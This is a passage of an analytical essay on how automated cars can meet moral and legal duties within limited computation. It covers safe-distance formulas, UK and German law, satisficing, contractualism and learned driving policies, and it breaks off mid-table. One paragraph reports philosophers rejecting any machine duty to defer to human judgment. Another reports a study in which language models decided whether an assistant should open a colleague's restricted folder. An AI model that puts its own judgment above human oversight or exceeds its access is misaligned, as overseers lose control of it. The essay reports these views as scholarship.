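5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

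Most of these are prohibitions. The fifth is a positive duty, but it applies only when the car can avoid a crash without causing another.

The rule about running into someone from behind becomes a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

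Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. Suppose also that the response time is half a second, acceleration is at most 2 metres per second squared, and braking is at least 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and at most 8 for the front car. Regulators would have to set the real values for response time, acceleration and braking.

| Part of the formula | Distance |
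|---|---|
| The rear car's travel before it starts to brake | 7.2 metres |
| The rear car's braking distance | 27.7 metres |
| The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 12.1 metres |
| Minimum distance between the cars | 22.8 metres |

The result is not especially cautious, since a two-second gap at this speed would be about 28 metres, but it depends heavily on B. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the subtracted part would disappear and the minimum distance would grow to about 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an extreme value would make every car treat the one in front as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

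A car that keeps this distance only has to measure the current gap, not search through every possible future. It cannot hit the car in front unless the gap first falls below the minimum. When that happens, there is by definition still just enough room to stop, even if the front driver brakes as hard as the formula allows. The rear car must then start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No crash happens in the meantime. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too short, so a proof about one such episode covers the whole trip.

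*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, describes the general pattern as an "instantly-checkable" condition paired with a response. If the condition holds when the car begins the response, the car will not collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states such guarantees as formal theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on.

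The car can also deal with each of the other vehicles separately. Each one limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car meets every limit by keeping to the lowest. With four other road users, the car makes four checks and does not have to consider the 27 combinations of their behaviour that slowed the planner in the earlier example.

This shortcut depends on which duties are on the list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a duty to speed up a little whenever someone approaches fast from behind. If another vehicle were braking in front, the car would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To resolve such contradictions, it would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation, and the proof would no longer work. This is the strongest argument for a short list, because adding even one well-meant duty can make a quick calculation slow.

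A car still has to choose among the safe plans, based on comfort and progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe manoeuvres as a driving instructor would ("overtake that car on your left") instead of by exact accelerations. They calculate that the planner then has to inspect at most 10,000 paths at a time, however far ahead it looks.

There would be no crashes if every driver followed the rules and nobody braked harder than the formula assumes, but human drivers will not do this. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls the assumption unrealistic but still uses the rules to decide who was responsible for a simulated crash. The responsible party is whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became unsafe.

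### Keeping third parties out of a crash

Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who wrote about constraints and costs with Thornton, later worked with Ford engineers on cases in which a car cannot keep all its duties. Ford has a policy of always following the law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the project began with the question of whether that policy applied to automated driving, and whether a car could ever be right to break a traffic law.

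In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) treat driving as a social contract whose terms are already in the law. They give the car three duties, in order of importance: to take due care towards every road user, to avoid harm, and to follow the traffic code. The duty of care is strict, so a car may not breach the duty it owes to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another, even if the overall result would be better.

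American law already lets a driver break the traffic code in an emergency. Under Florida's jury instructions, a driver who pleads necessity must show, among other things, that the danger was imminent, that there was no other reasonable way to avoid it, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. Comparing those harms in a fraction of a second would be hard for a car, but the strict duty of care makes the comparison nearly unnecessary. If the car may swerve only where it endangers nobody new, the only harm it can cause is a broken traffic rule, and it just has to predict whether there would otherwise be a collision.

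To implement this in software, D'Amato and colleagues draw three zones around the car. If someone enters the outermost zone, the car may have to brake uncomfortably. The middle zone extends to the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, given the speeds, the road surface and what other people can reasonably be expected to do. Entry into the innermost zone means a collision. Someone who is about to enter the middle zone, perhaps by stepping into the road, is an "imminent hazard". The car may take a path that passes close to that person if it has no better one, but not a path that brings anyone else into the middle zone. It may break the traffic code only to avoid a collision, and only if it can be driving legally again, or have stopped safely, by the end of its plan, which covers about ten seconds. Without that second condition, the car might avoid one crash by steering into another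 just after the plan ends.

The table applies the rule to four crash dilemmas. D'Amato and colleagues discuss the two that involve a centre line, and the answers to the other two follow from the same reasoning.

| Danger ahead | What is to the side | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out | An empty lane across a double yellow line | Cross the line |
| A pedestrian steps out | An oncoming car across the line | Brake in its lane |
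| Five pedestrians step out | One person on the pavement | Brake in its lane |
| A pedestrian steps out | A wall | Brake in its lane |

In three of the four cases, the rule leaves the car only one option, to stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can. The car does not have to count the people, estimate their injuries or compare their ages. This removes much of the car's work, because predicting what a crash will do to each person is much harder than predicting whether there will be a crash.

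The rule is stricter than Foot's distinction, because it forbids the car to turn towards one person to spare five, which Foot allows a trolley driver to do. D'Amato and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1985 that we may not violate one person's rights for the greater good. Her paper supports them only partly, because in it she also held that a bystander may divert the trolley onto the one person, a view she gave up in 2008. Hölzer takes the long dispute over such cases as a reason for caution about redirecting cars at all, and concludes that braking should be the default in a crash.

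The rule does not settle every conflict. If two people step out together, both are imminent hazards, and protecting third parties gives the car no reason to prefer one to the other. The rule also helps little when the car would have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance pass. When no collision is imminent, the car has to follow the traffic code, but the code requires it both to make way and to stay behind the line. Unless the law provides an exception, somebody still has to rank the two duties.

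### The careful and competent driver in British law

Legislators often set one general standard instead of listing everything a driver must do. California tells juries that a driver must use reasonable care, keep a lookout, and control the vehicle's speed and movement. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes argues that this standard already establishes how safe an automated car has to be.

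Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a similar standard. A vehicle passes the act's "self-driving test" if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The act also requires a statement of safety principles to guide the minister who authorises vehicles. The statement must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall.

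*Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation paper on the draft statement, explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard for machines. The government decided against that, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it.

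National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* gives the wording of the draft's ten principles. They cover traffic law, control of the vehicle, hazards, road and weather conditions, predictable behaviour, safety for everyone, care around vulnerable people, the emergency services, the limits of the car's design, and local conditions. The principle on traffic law brings in the whole of the Highway Code, so the ten are less manageable than they look beside a list of 200 rules. The standard probably limits a car's duties more by requiring the car to match a careful and competent human driver. Such a driver does not notice everything or save everyone, so the car does not have to either.

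The consultation opened on 17 June 2026 and closed on 9 September. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that the Department for Transport would analyse the responses. The principles have no effect until Parliament approves them. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government planned to present them in 2027. He said ministers might also use them when deciding whether to investigate an incident and whether to impose a penalty. After a crash, ministers could therefore judge a company against a principle that its designers had read as general guidance.

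### Fewer decisions for German cars

German law leaves the car less to decide. The Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 is based on the 2017 report of an ethics commission that the government appointed in 2016. The act requires every autonomous car to have a system for avoiding accidents. If the car cannot avoid all harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex, so the car does not need to detect those characteristics.

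The commission also said that the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it, which is close to the rule about third parties that Gerdes and the Ford engineers proposed. Yet it accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The act does not specify whether a car may steer towards one person to save two. One objection to this omission is that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take measures that protect life, which may require rules that keep the number of deaths as low as possible.

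The German act has a simpler rule for everyday conflicts. A car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. This should work well when a parked van blocks the lane and the car would have to cross a solid line to pass, because both vehicles can wait. It works badly when an ambulance is behind the car, because waiting for approval causes the delay that the car ought to prevent.

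### Limits on where and when a car may drive

A company can remove many duties before the car sets off by restricting the conditions in which it drives. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, can include the type of road, the speed limit and the weather. Germany allows autonomous cars only in areas that the authorities have approved. In Britain, the government must assess a vehicle for the locations and circumstances in which its makers intend it to travel, and the draft principles require the vehicle to stay within its design limits.

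Suppose the car from the street scene may drive only on motorways in dry weather. It will rarely have to pass a cyclist, avoid frightening one, yield at a crossing or wait for an oncoming car. This leaves eight of the twelve duties, and the number of ways to keep or break them falls from 4,096 to 256. The car also has fewer things to recognise and kinds of behaviour to predict, which probably saves more work than the shorter list of duties does.

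The restriction makes these situations rare, but the duties still apply. If a driver gets out of a broken-down car and walks across the motorway, the automated car still must not hit them, although its designers may have tested it on very few pedestrians. The limits also create new duties. The car has to detect that fog is forming, or that roadworks have sent it onto an ordinary street, and it needs a safe way to stop driving itself when that happens.

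Hölzer warns against what he calls the "ODD fallacy" (ODD stands for operational design domain), the mistaken belief that a car which drives well in one environment will do equally well in others. A good safety record on motorways is evidence that the car can fulfil its duties there, but very little evidence of how it will behave at a crossing.

### What counts as careful

The obvious objection to a broad standard is that it just moves the difficulty to deciding what its words mean. The British consultations support this. When the government asked what careful and competent driving was, respondents listed behaviours such as smooth braking and anticipating hazards, but no clear definition emerged. Members of the public in workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) note in *Being good (at driving)* that researchers have been trying to define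 good driving for over a century and have not yet reconciled their many principles.

Responses to the draft principles disagree about how strict they should be, and the draft could develop in either direction. The technology industry body techUK supports the standard but wants further guidance on it, and wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, describe their law firm's case for firmer wording. The firm would require cars to take active steps to minimise risk, where the draft has them "seek" to do so, and it thinks that being "considerate" around vulnerable people is a weak requirement.

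D'Amato and colleagues believe that existing law already provides much of the interpretation engineers need. In Texas, for example, drivers must stay in a single lane as far as is practical, and an appeal court has explained that they may leave it to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. But they acknowledge that such rulings apply in only one state and that very few traffic offences ever reach an appeal court. Engineers will have to do the rest of the interpreting themselves.

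They can at least do so before the car is on the road. Once someone has decided what a reasonable distance is, the car needs only a moment to calculate 22.8 metres. A phrase like "reasonable care" does not answer the moral question, so the complaint is fair on that point, but it does not show that the car will have too much to compute.

A poor interpretation can still be dangerous. D'Amato and colleagues say that the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is considerably larger than the duty of care requires, because Mobileye designed it to guarantee no crashes. A car that is not allowed to bring anyone new into its middle zone has fewer ways to escape when that zone is large. If a pedestrian steps out, the car might not move into a gap in the next lane that a careful driver would have taken.

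### Harm that a blameless car allows

A car can fulfil every duty on a short list and still let someone die whom it could easily have saved. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, imagines an automated car waiting at a crossing while a pedestrian walks in front of it. A distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 miles per hour. The automated car detects this and could avoid the collision by pulling into the next lane, but the distracted driver would then continue onto the crossing. Even if he braked, he would need 40 feet to stop and might still hit the pedestrian. If the automated car stayed where it was, it would absorb much of the impact, and its passenger might suffer only whiplash.

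The principles of D'Amato and colleagues seem to allow the car to pull away. The next lane is clear, so the car brings nobody new into its zone, and it breaks no traffic law. The fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is less clear. It requires the car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another, and people could disagree about whether moving aside causes the distracted driver to hit the pedestrian. The published rules do not settle this because, as *Algorithmic Ethics* points out, Mobileye did not state them in a formal logic from which anyone could derive an answer.

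D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but they think two advantages make up for this. A crash stays among the people already involved in it, and everyone else can trust that no car will calculate that hitting them is worthwhile. Goodall's example also shows why a car should not aim only to minimise harm. A utilitarian car would stay in place even if the impact paralysed its passenger, because the pedestrian would otherwise die. Goodall expects most people to find that unacceptable.

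The defence is much weaker when helping does almost no harm. If the waiting car were empty, staying put would damage only property, and it is hard to see whose rights would be at stake. Designers could add a duty for that case, but the car would then have to predict what would happen to other people if it moved away, as well as check that its own path is clear. Designers would soon think of similar exceptions. Each would save some people but bring back some of the computation that the short list of duties was supposed to avoid.

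### Help that the law requires

The law sometimes requires people to help others. Goodall explains that common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the United States, usually imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so a person can legally walk away from someone who is drowning. It makes exceptions for people who caused the danger, have a special relationship with the victim, as parents do, or have agreed to perform rescues, as lifeguards do. Anyone who starts a rescue must continue it, since others may have held back because of it. Many countries in Europe and Latin America penalise people who fail to give aid.

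These laws apply to people, not products, so a car with nobody in it may fall outside them. But it would be strange if replacing the driver with software meant that an injured person lost the right to be helped. Drivers must also make way for emergency vehicles, and under the British draft, automated cars should detect and respond to instructions from the emergency services. A list of only negative duties would therefore fall short of the law.

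The list of duties could still be short. The duties to make way for an ambulance and to stop after a crash begin with a definite event, such as a siren or an impact, so designers can prepare a response to each, and the number of these duties does not grow with every chance to do good. A general duty to aid strangers is more demanding because the car would have to keep looking for people in need, but it could send its camera footage to human staff, who could call an ambulance. The staff would have minutes to decide while the car continued planning its path.

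## The view that good enough moral decisions suffice

A short list of duties saves computation by leaving some duties out. Some philosophers and computer scientists would rather keep all the duties and spend less effort on most decisions, as people do when they drive. A driver heading home behind a cyclist thinks hard only when she hears a siren or something looks odd. She does not reconsider the solid line, the cyclist's nerves and her passenger's comfort ten times a second.

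### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956 for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. For example, someone selling a house can set a minimum price and take the first offer that reaches it, without knowing what later buyers would have paid. She may raise that minimum if good offers come quickly, or lower it if none come.

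Satisficing shortens the search most when good enough plans are common. Suppose one plan in 20 is good enough and a car's planner tries plans in random order. It will need about 20 tries on average to find one, whether there are 400 plans or the 390,625 in the earlier example. If only four of the 390,625 are good enough, it will need about 78,000 tries on average.

Simon was describing how people and organisations choose. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed satisficing as a standard of rightness, on which an act can be right if its consequences are good enough. Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that such a standard lets people make things worse for no reason. It would permit a car to hold up an ambulance for ten seconds, even if letting it through would make no one worse off, provided the result was still good enough. Bradley's objection is a serious problem for satisficing as a standard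 of rightness, but not as a decision procedure. An engineer can let the planner stop searching once it has an acceptable plan, and still require it to choose the best plan it has found.

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, an essay about robots that care for patients, the philosopher Gary Comstock and a co-author argue that good enough moral decisions suffice for machines. A prima facie duty is one that a person must fulfil unless a weightier duty overrides it. They criticize EthEl, a robot that Michael and Susan Anderson designed to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine. EthEl scores each action from −2 to +2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Soon after a missed dose, a reminder scores 0, 0 and −1, and silence scores 0, 0 and 2, so EthEl does not remind her. Later, when the delay has become dangerous, a reminder scores 2, 2 and −1, and EthEl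 reminds her.

Comstock and his co-author would eventually replace EthEl's three duties with one. They argue that people have a single overriding duty, to bring about enough expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. They consider the objection that machines have more duties than people, but reply that they cannot think of any plausible extra ones. Their only candidate is a duty to always defer to human judgment, which they reject because human judgment is prone to prejudice.

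The view that good enough moral decisions suffice overlooks duties that apply to automated cars but not to human drivers. An automated car has to detect when it has left the conditions its designers intended, and German law requires it to ask a human supervisor before it breaks a traffic rule. A utilitarian could answer that these duties are only ways of promoting welfare, but the car still has to carry them out.

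Having a single duty also saves less work than it seems to. The imagined robot HedonMed considers every relevant fact and finds *all* the actions that are good enough, whereas Simon's house seller stops at the first acceptable offer. When HedonMed's clock predicts that it cannot finish in time, it falls back on rules of thumb like those in Hare's two-level theory. It keeps calculating and replaces the rule's answer once it has its own. A car built this way, with a tenth of a second for each plan, would follow its rules of thumb nearly all the time, so its designers would still have to write the list of duties.

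The threshold for a good enough decision is another difficulty. Comstock and his co-author call a decision adequate if it makes some people happier and nobody less happy. Almost nothing a car does in traffic would meet this standard, since waiting behind a cyclist delays the passenger and overtaking may frighten the cyclist. Their own example of a doctor who leaves one patient in mild pain to save another's life also fails to meet it.

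### Cheap rules and imagined bargains

Contractualism is the view that people should treat each other in ways that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiation is usually far too slow, so Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that people approximate it with shortcuts, which they choose by weighing effort against accuracy. One kind of shortcut replaces the negotiation, as when a driver imagines what a cyclist would say or recalls what people settled on in similar cases. The other kind replaces the single case with a general standard, such as a minimum clearance for passing any cyclist. The method that takes the least effort combines both kinds by applying a stored rule.

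The ideal differs from utilitarianism. Levine, Chater and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never agree. The economist John Nash's bargaining solution is the division with the largest *product* of gains. Here that is five tokens each, which gives gains of $5 and $10 and a product of 50, while giving everything to one person makes the product zero.

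Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply the theory to machines. An AI system should choose whichever method gives the greatest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method)

Deliberation is worth the effort when the stakes are high. Suppose following a rule would bring two people gains of 4 and 5, while simulating a negotiation between them would bring gains of 5 and 6. Multiplying each pair of gains gives 20 for the rule and 30 for the simulation. If we subtract 1 for the effort of using the rule and 15 for the effort of running the simulation, the rule is better, by 19 to 15. If the gains are three times as large, the products are 180 and 270, and the simulation is better, by 255 to 179.

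This formula, which Levine and colleagues offer as only one way to state the idea, has a flaw. Measuring the original gains and costs in a unit a third the size would also triple every number. The simulation would then win by 225 to 177, although nothing in the situation had changed. With two people, using the square root of the product would fix this. The general idea survives, but the formula is not yet reliable enough to use in a car.

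Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models, using 120 easy and 120 hard stories about AI assistants. In one hard story, a research assistant needs a single figure from a colleague's restricted folder to complete a $1 million grant application, and the colleague can't be reached. In the easy version, the figure would save 15 minutes on a footnote, and the folder holds confidential genetic data. In separate prompts, the researchers told the models to follow obvious rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between these methods. Models given the choice were to simulate a negotiation only if both the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. In a fourth prompt, the researchers just asked for an answer.

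Following rules took little text and worked well on the easy stories but badly on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost perfect on both but used the most text. Models that chose their own method fell between the two. They usually followed rules on easy stories and negotiated more often on hard ones.

These results show that a model can vary its effort when someone tells it how. They are weaker evidence that its decisions were good. The researchers marked the answers by their own contractualist standard, on which breaking the rule was right in every hard story and wrong in every easy one. The negotiation prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit, which the researchers then rewarded in their marking. The stories also made the stakes of the hard cases explicit by stating a sum of money, and an automated driver would not have that information on the street.

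People seem to adjust their effort in this way. In *Resource rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found that as the stakes rose in two moral dilemmas, people relied less on a general rule and more on an effortful method. The evidence that language models do the same was mixed. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) cautions that people's choice of method depends on more than computing capacity, since some people prefer one kind of judgment and quick, habitual decisions persist.

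The theory's account of what rules are for may be its most useful part for a car. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" might permit an ordinary car carrying medical staff and exclude an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. A system that treats the sign as a summary of what people would agree to has some basis for handling both cases. It could also revise a stored rule when the facts that justified it change.

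One worry about bargaining as a model for road users is that it favours whoever has less to lose if talks fail. A cyclist has far more to lose from a collision than a person in a car. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that bargaining theory can justify exploitation, such as very low pay for a worker with no alternative. A designer could avoid this by giving the cyclist a right to safety before the imagined bargaining starts.

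### Looking widely or looking ahead

An agent that economises on moral thinking has to decide what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, a workshop paper of January 2026, describe two ways to save effort. The agent can consider fewer people and fewer of the ways they affect each other, which reduces its "breadth", or it can follow the consequences for fewer steps, which reduces its "depth". In their simplest model, the cost of thinking is

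αb + βbHᵖ

Here b is the number of people or things considered plus the number of links between them, H is the number of steps ahead, and the other letters are constants.

Suppose the three constants are 1 and the car has a budget of 150. The car, the cyclist, the pedestrian, the oncoming car and the ambulance make five items with ten links between pairs, so b is 15 and the car can look 9 steps ahead. If it also considers the passenger separately, b rises to 21 and it can look only 6 steps ahead. If it considers only itself and the cyclist, b falls to 3 and it can look 49 steps ahead, but it will not take the ambulance into account. The model leaves out the work of comparing many possible plans, so the real trade-off is probably worse.

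Planning too few steps ahead can reverse a decision. Kanwal and colleagues imagine a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Over two steps, punishing the connector along with the extremists scores −0.088, against −0.297 for punishing only the extremists. Over ten steps, resentment builds up and the scores become −0.715 and −0.581, so punishing only the extremists is better. A moderator that planned only two steps ahead would choose the policy that is worse over ten, without any sign of the mistake.

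They also treat moral theories as different ways of using limited computation. Duties rule out options before the agent compares outcomes, an ethics of care concentrates on people close by, and virtue works like a trained habit that doesn't require looking ahead. They call these sketches caricatures, and a Kantian would certainly not accept that duties exist to save computation. But engineers have built versions of all three approaches.

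### Norms that belong to a setting

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz have argued that people do not search through every norm they know. In 2017 work with Joseph Austerweil, they described norms as a network in which the setting activates only some norms. A library, for example, brings to mind the norms of keeping quiet and returning books, but not the norm of tipping waiters.

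A car could use the same method in four steps:

1. It identifies the setting from cues such as the type of road, the signs and the sound of a siren.
2. It activates the duties that its designers have linked to those cues.
3. It checks its plans against the active duties only.
4. It updates the active set whenever a cue appears or disappears.

On a motorway, a car with 200 rules might have only 30 active, without the duty not to scare farm animals. Checking five manoeuvres against 30 rules takes 150 checks instead of 1,000, which is a small difference for a computer. The car probably gains more from having fewer things to look for and fewer duties that can interact.

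The method depends heavily on the first step. If a horse has escaped onto the motorway, the car must detect it to activate the dormant duty about horses. The designers therefore cannot switch off the detection of rare things along with the duties about them. They can leave a general, low-computation detector running, such as one that flags any large moving object it cannot classify.

### An ethical check when ordinary plans fail

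Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues took another approach in 2016, with unmanned aircraft as their main example. Their agent has a library of ordinary plans, which its designers have made sure in advance are ethically acceptable. In normal operation it picks a plan that suits its goal and does no ethical reasoning. If no ordinary plan applies, or its current plan fails, it gets new options from a planner. It then uses a fixed ranking of ethical principles to compare the principles each option would break, and carries out the least bad option.

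This confines the slow reasoning to rare moments and makes the agent fairly easy to check. Dennis and colleagues used a program that explores an agent's possible decisions to prove that their agent always chose the most ethical plan available, as far as it knew. The proof does not cover whether the agent's beliefs are true, so the agent could still choose to land in a crowded field that it mistakes for an empty one.

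In the street scene, though, the ordinary plan of following the cyclist does not fail, so nothing triggers the ethical check. The car keeps its distance, stays in its lane and moves steadily towards its destination while the ambulance waits behind it. Designers would have to count an unmet duty as a failure too, which means the car would have to keep monitoring at least the most important duties even when everything seems to be going well. The approach still saves work, because monitoring one plan takes much less computation than searching for a new one.

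### Helping whoever is near

Another way to contain positive duties is to limit them by distance, as Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) do in *Moral Rebel Agents*. They simulate a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims. A user has told the vehicle to save one of them. The vehicle can carry two people at a time to a safe haven and must reach each victim within 45 units of time. Five 4-by-4 hazard zones are scattered over the grid, and entering one breaks a norm.

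An agent that helps others considers only victims within five cells. If distance means horizontal and vertical moves, that is at most 61 of the 400 cells. The agent keeps a list of tasks, such as moving to the assigned victim, picking him up and driving to the haven. When another victim comes within range, it considers adding a detour to this list rather than making a whole new plan. It scores the situation as it would be just after picking up that victim, with 100 points for each person rescued, 50 for each person on board and −100 for each death, minus the time used and any exposure to hazards. If the score improves, it puts the detour at the front of the list and rebuilds the remaining tasks from there.

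The researchers compared five agents on the same 1,000 random grids. The last column shows the results when hazard zones did not slow the vehicle.

| Agent | Detours to help others | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | None | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | If the score improves | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | None | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | If the score improves | Yes | 50.7% |
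| Dutiful | If the score improves and the assigned victim can still be saved | Yes | 81.1% |

The utilitarian agent probably does poorly because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a second victim is four cells away. Picking her up adds 50 points and subtracts 4, so the agent makes the detour. The score covers only the moment of the pick-up, so it leaves out the assigned victim's death if the detour causes him to die ten steps later.

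The dutiful agent also checks whether it can make a detour and still reach its assigned victim in time. If the route through the second victim would take 26 units of time, it accepts the detour when the assigned victim has 30 units left and refuses when he has 24. This agent saved an average of 1.54 people per grid, against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, so keeping its promise did not reduce the number of people it helped. However, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also limited the dutiful agent to one extra rescue per mission, which may account for some of the difference.

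Whether a simple rule is good enough can depend on a single fact about the agent's environment, such as how long it takes to move through a hazard. When hazards took no extra time, the deontic agent lost about 19 of every 100 assigned victims by avoiding them, all of whom the amoral agent saved by driving straight through. When each step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one, the amoral agent saved 72.6 percent of assigned victims, while the deontic agent saved 81.3 percent and the dutiful agent 81.2 percent.

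The experiment shows that a few simple checks can produce sensible behaviour. The researchers recorded the length of the missions but not the computer's running time, so the experiment does not measure how much computation the checks save. They also did not vary the radius or compare the repairs with full replanning. A computer could easily compare all 120 orders for visiting five victims, but a limit on distance would matter much more with 15 victims, for whom there are about 1.3 trillion orders.

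Singer would object that distance makes no moral difference. A designer can accept this and still use a radius as a decision procedure, because a vehicle can usually do the most for people nearby. For a car, time would be a better measure than distance. At 50 kilometres per hour, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead is about three seconds away, while one 10 metres behind may not matter to the car's decision.

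### Driving policies learned from data

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns what the sensors detect into steering and braking, or into a short planned path. Engineers train it on examples of driving instead of writing rules for it. Nvidia engineers demonstrated a network in 2016 that steered a car directly from camera images. In 2024 Tesla said that a single network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code in its software for city streets.

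Kanwal and colleagues would call such a policy a trained habit. The engineers do the heavy computation before the car sets off. On the road, a network of fixed size takes about the same time to produce its output whether three duties apply or thirty, so adding duties no longer risks overrunning the planning cycle. For speed alone, this is probably the best available answer to the demandingness problem.

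But the network contains no entry for the duty to yield or any other duty. If it slows down at crossings, it does so because the drivers in its training data slowed down in similar scenes. It will also learn their faults. A network trained on the drivers in the Portland study that Himmelreich cites might learn to stop less often for black pedestrians, even though nobody wrote such a rule.

Good examples may not be enough either. In 2018, researchers at Waymo reported that imitating 30 million examples of expert driving did not produce a network that could handle complex situations. They added artificial mistakes for the network to recover from, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The penalties represented some of a driver's duties during training, but the finished network still had no list of duties.

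Networks trained on correct behaviour can also learn the wrong rule. Pim de Haan and colleagues gave an example in 2019. If the training images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, a network may learn to brake when the light is on, rather than in response to the pedestrian who made the driver brake. It would predict the recorded driving very well but fail on the road.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas could derive a car's duties from a model of its controller and find a gap in them, but a large learned policy is harder to check. Engineers mostly have to run it through many situations and count its failures, which tells them little about situations they did not think of. They can add a separate checker that tests each proposed path against a few written rules, such as Mobileye's safe distance, and brakes if the path breaks one. This does not help with duties that are hard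 to express as geometry, such as not frightening a cyclist.

A learned policy's decisions are also harder to explain. When a planner with ranked rules crosses a solid line, an engineer can look up which rule outranked the one against crossing. A learned policy gives the engineer only a long series of calculations. Engineers can train a second system to describe the car's behaviour in words, but the description may be plausible without giving the real cause. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), warn that instilling ethics by such opaque methods undermines trust, and that people will not use a machine they do not trust. A cyclist whom the car has brushed past may have a stronger complaint than people who decline to use it, since nobody can tell her whether the car took her into account.

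### Telling routine cases from the rest

Each of these shortcuts needs a quick way to recognise the cases it does not suit. Hare's two-level theory and Stenseke's hybrids have the same difficulty, which is an instance of the frame problem.

Defenders can reply that recognising a hard case is often much easier than solving it. A siren is easy to detect, even if it is hard to work out where the car should go. A fixed trigger can determine when the car deliberates, so the car does not have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. The trigger will sometimes be wrong, but designers can choose which kind of mistake is more common. They should make it sensitive, because a missed emergency may kill someone, while a false alarm wastes some time.

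In an invented example, a fleet meets a million traffic scenes a day, and one in a thousand is unusual. The trigger for deliberation catches 95 percent of the unusual scenes and wrongly reacts to 2 percent of the ordinary ones. A routine decision takes a hundredth of a second, and deliberation adds two seconds.

| | Scenes per day |
|---|---|
| Unusual, and the car deliberates | 950 |
| Unusual, and the car treats them as routine | 50 |
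| Ordinary, but the car deliberates anyway | 19,980 |
| Ordinary, and the car treats them as routine | 979,020 |

The average decision takes about a twentieth of a second, so even a trigger that fires too readily adds little time overall. But when a decision takes two seconds, the car needs a safe action in the meantime. Unless an ambulance is close behind, slowing down is usually the best choice because it also gives the car more time to decide.

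The 50 missed scenes are the harder part of the objection. A more sensitive trigger would catch some of them, but not those in which every cue looks normal. The fleet's operators can find some of these afterwards by searching the recordings for complaints, sudden braking and near misses, and can add a new cue or retrain the policy. People learn to drive in a similar way, and they also miss things that looked routine. This makes the method reasonable where a first mistake is likely to be small, such as following a cyclist too closely for a minute. For mistakes that could kill someone, it is safer to keep a few strict checks running whatever kind of case the car has detected.

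## What failures on the road show about missed duties

If a car breaches a duty because it has too many duties to compute, its logs should contain planning cycles that finished late or searches that a timer cut short. Companies rarely publish such logs, but they have to explain some failures to regulators, often in enough detail to identify which of the four steps of tracking a duty failed: having it on record, recognising that it applies, checking a plan against it, or settling conflicts with other duties.

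The table does this for seven failures of driverless taxis in American cities. None of the companies' explanations involves a car's computer running out of time.

| Failure | Step that most likely failed | What is still unclear |
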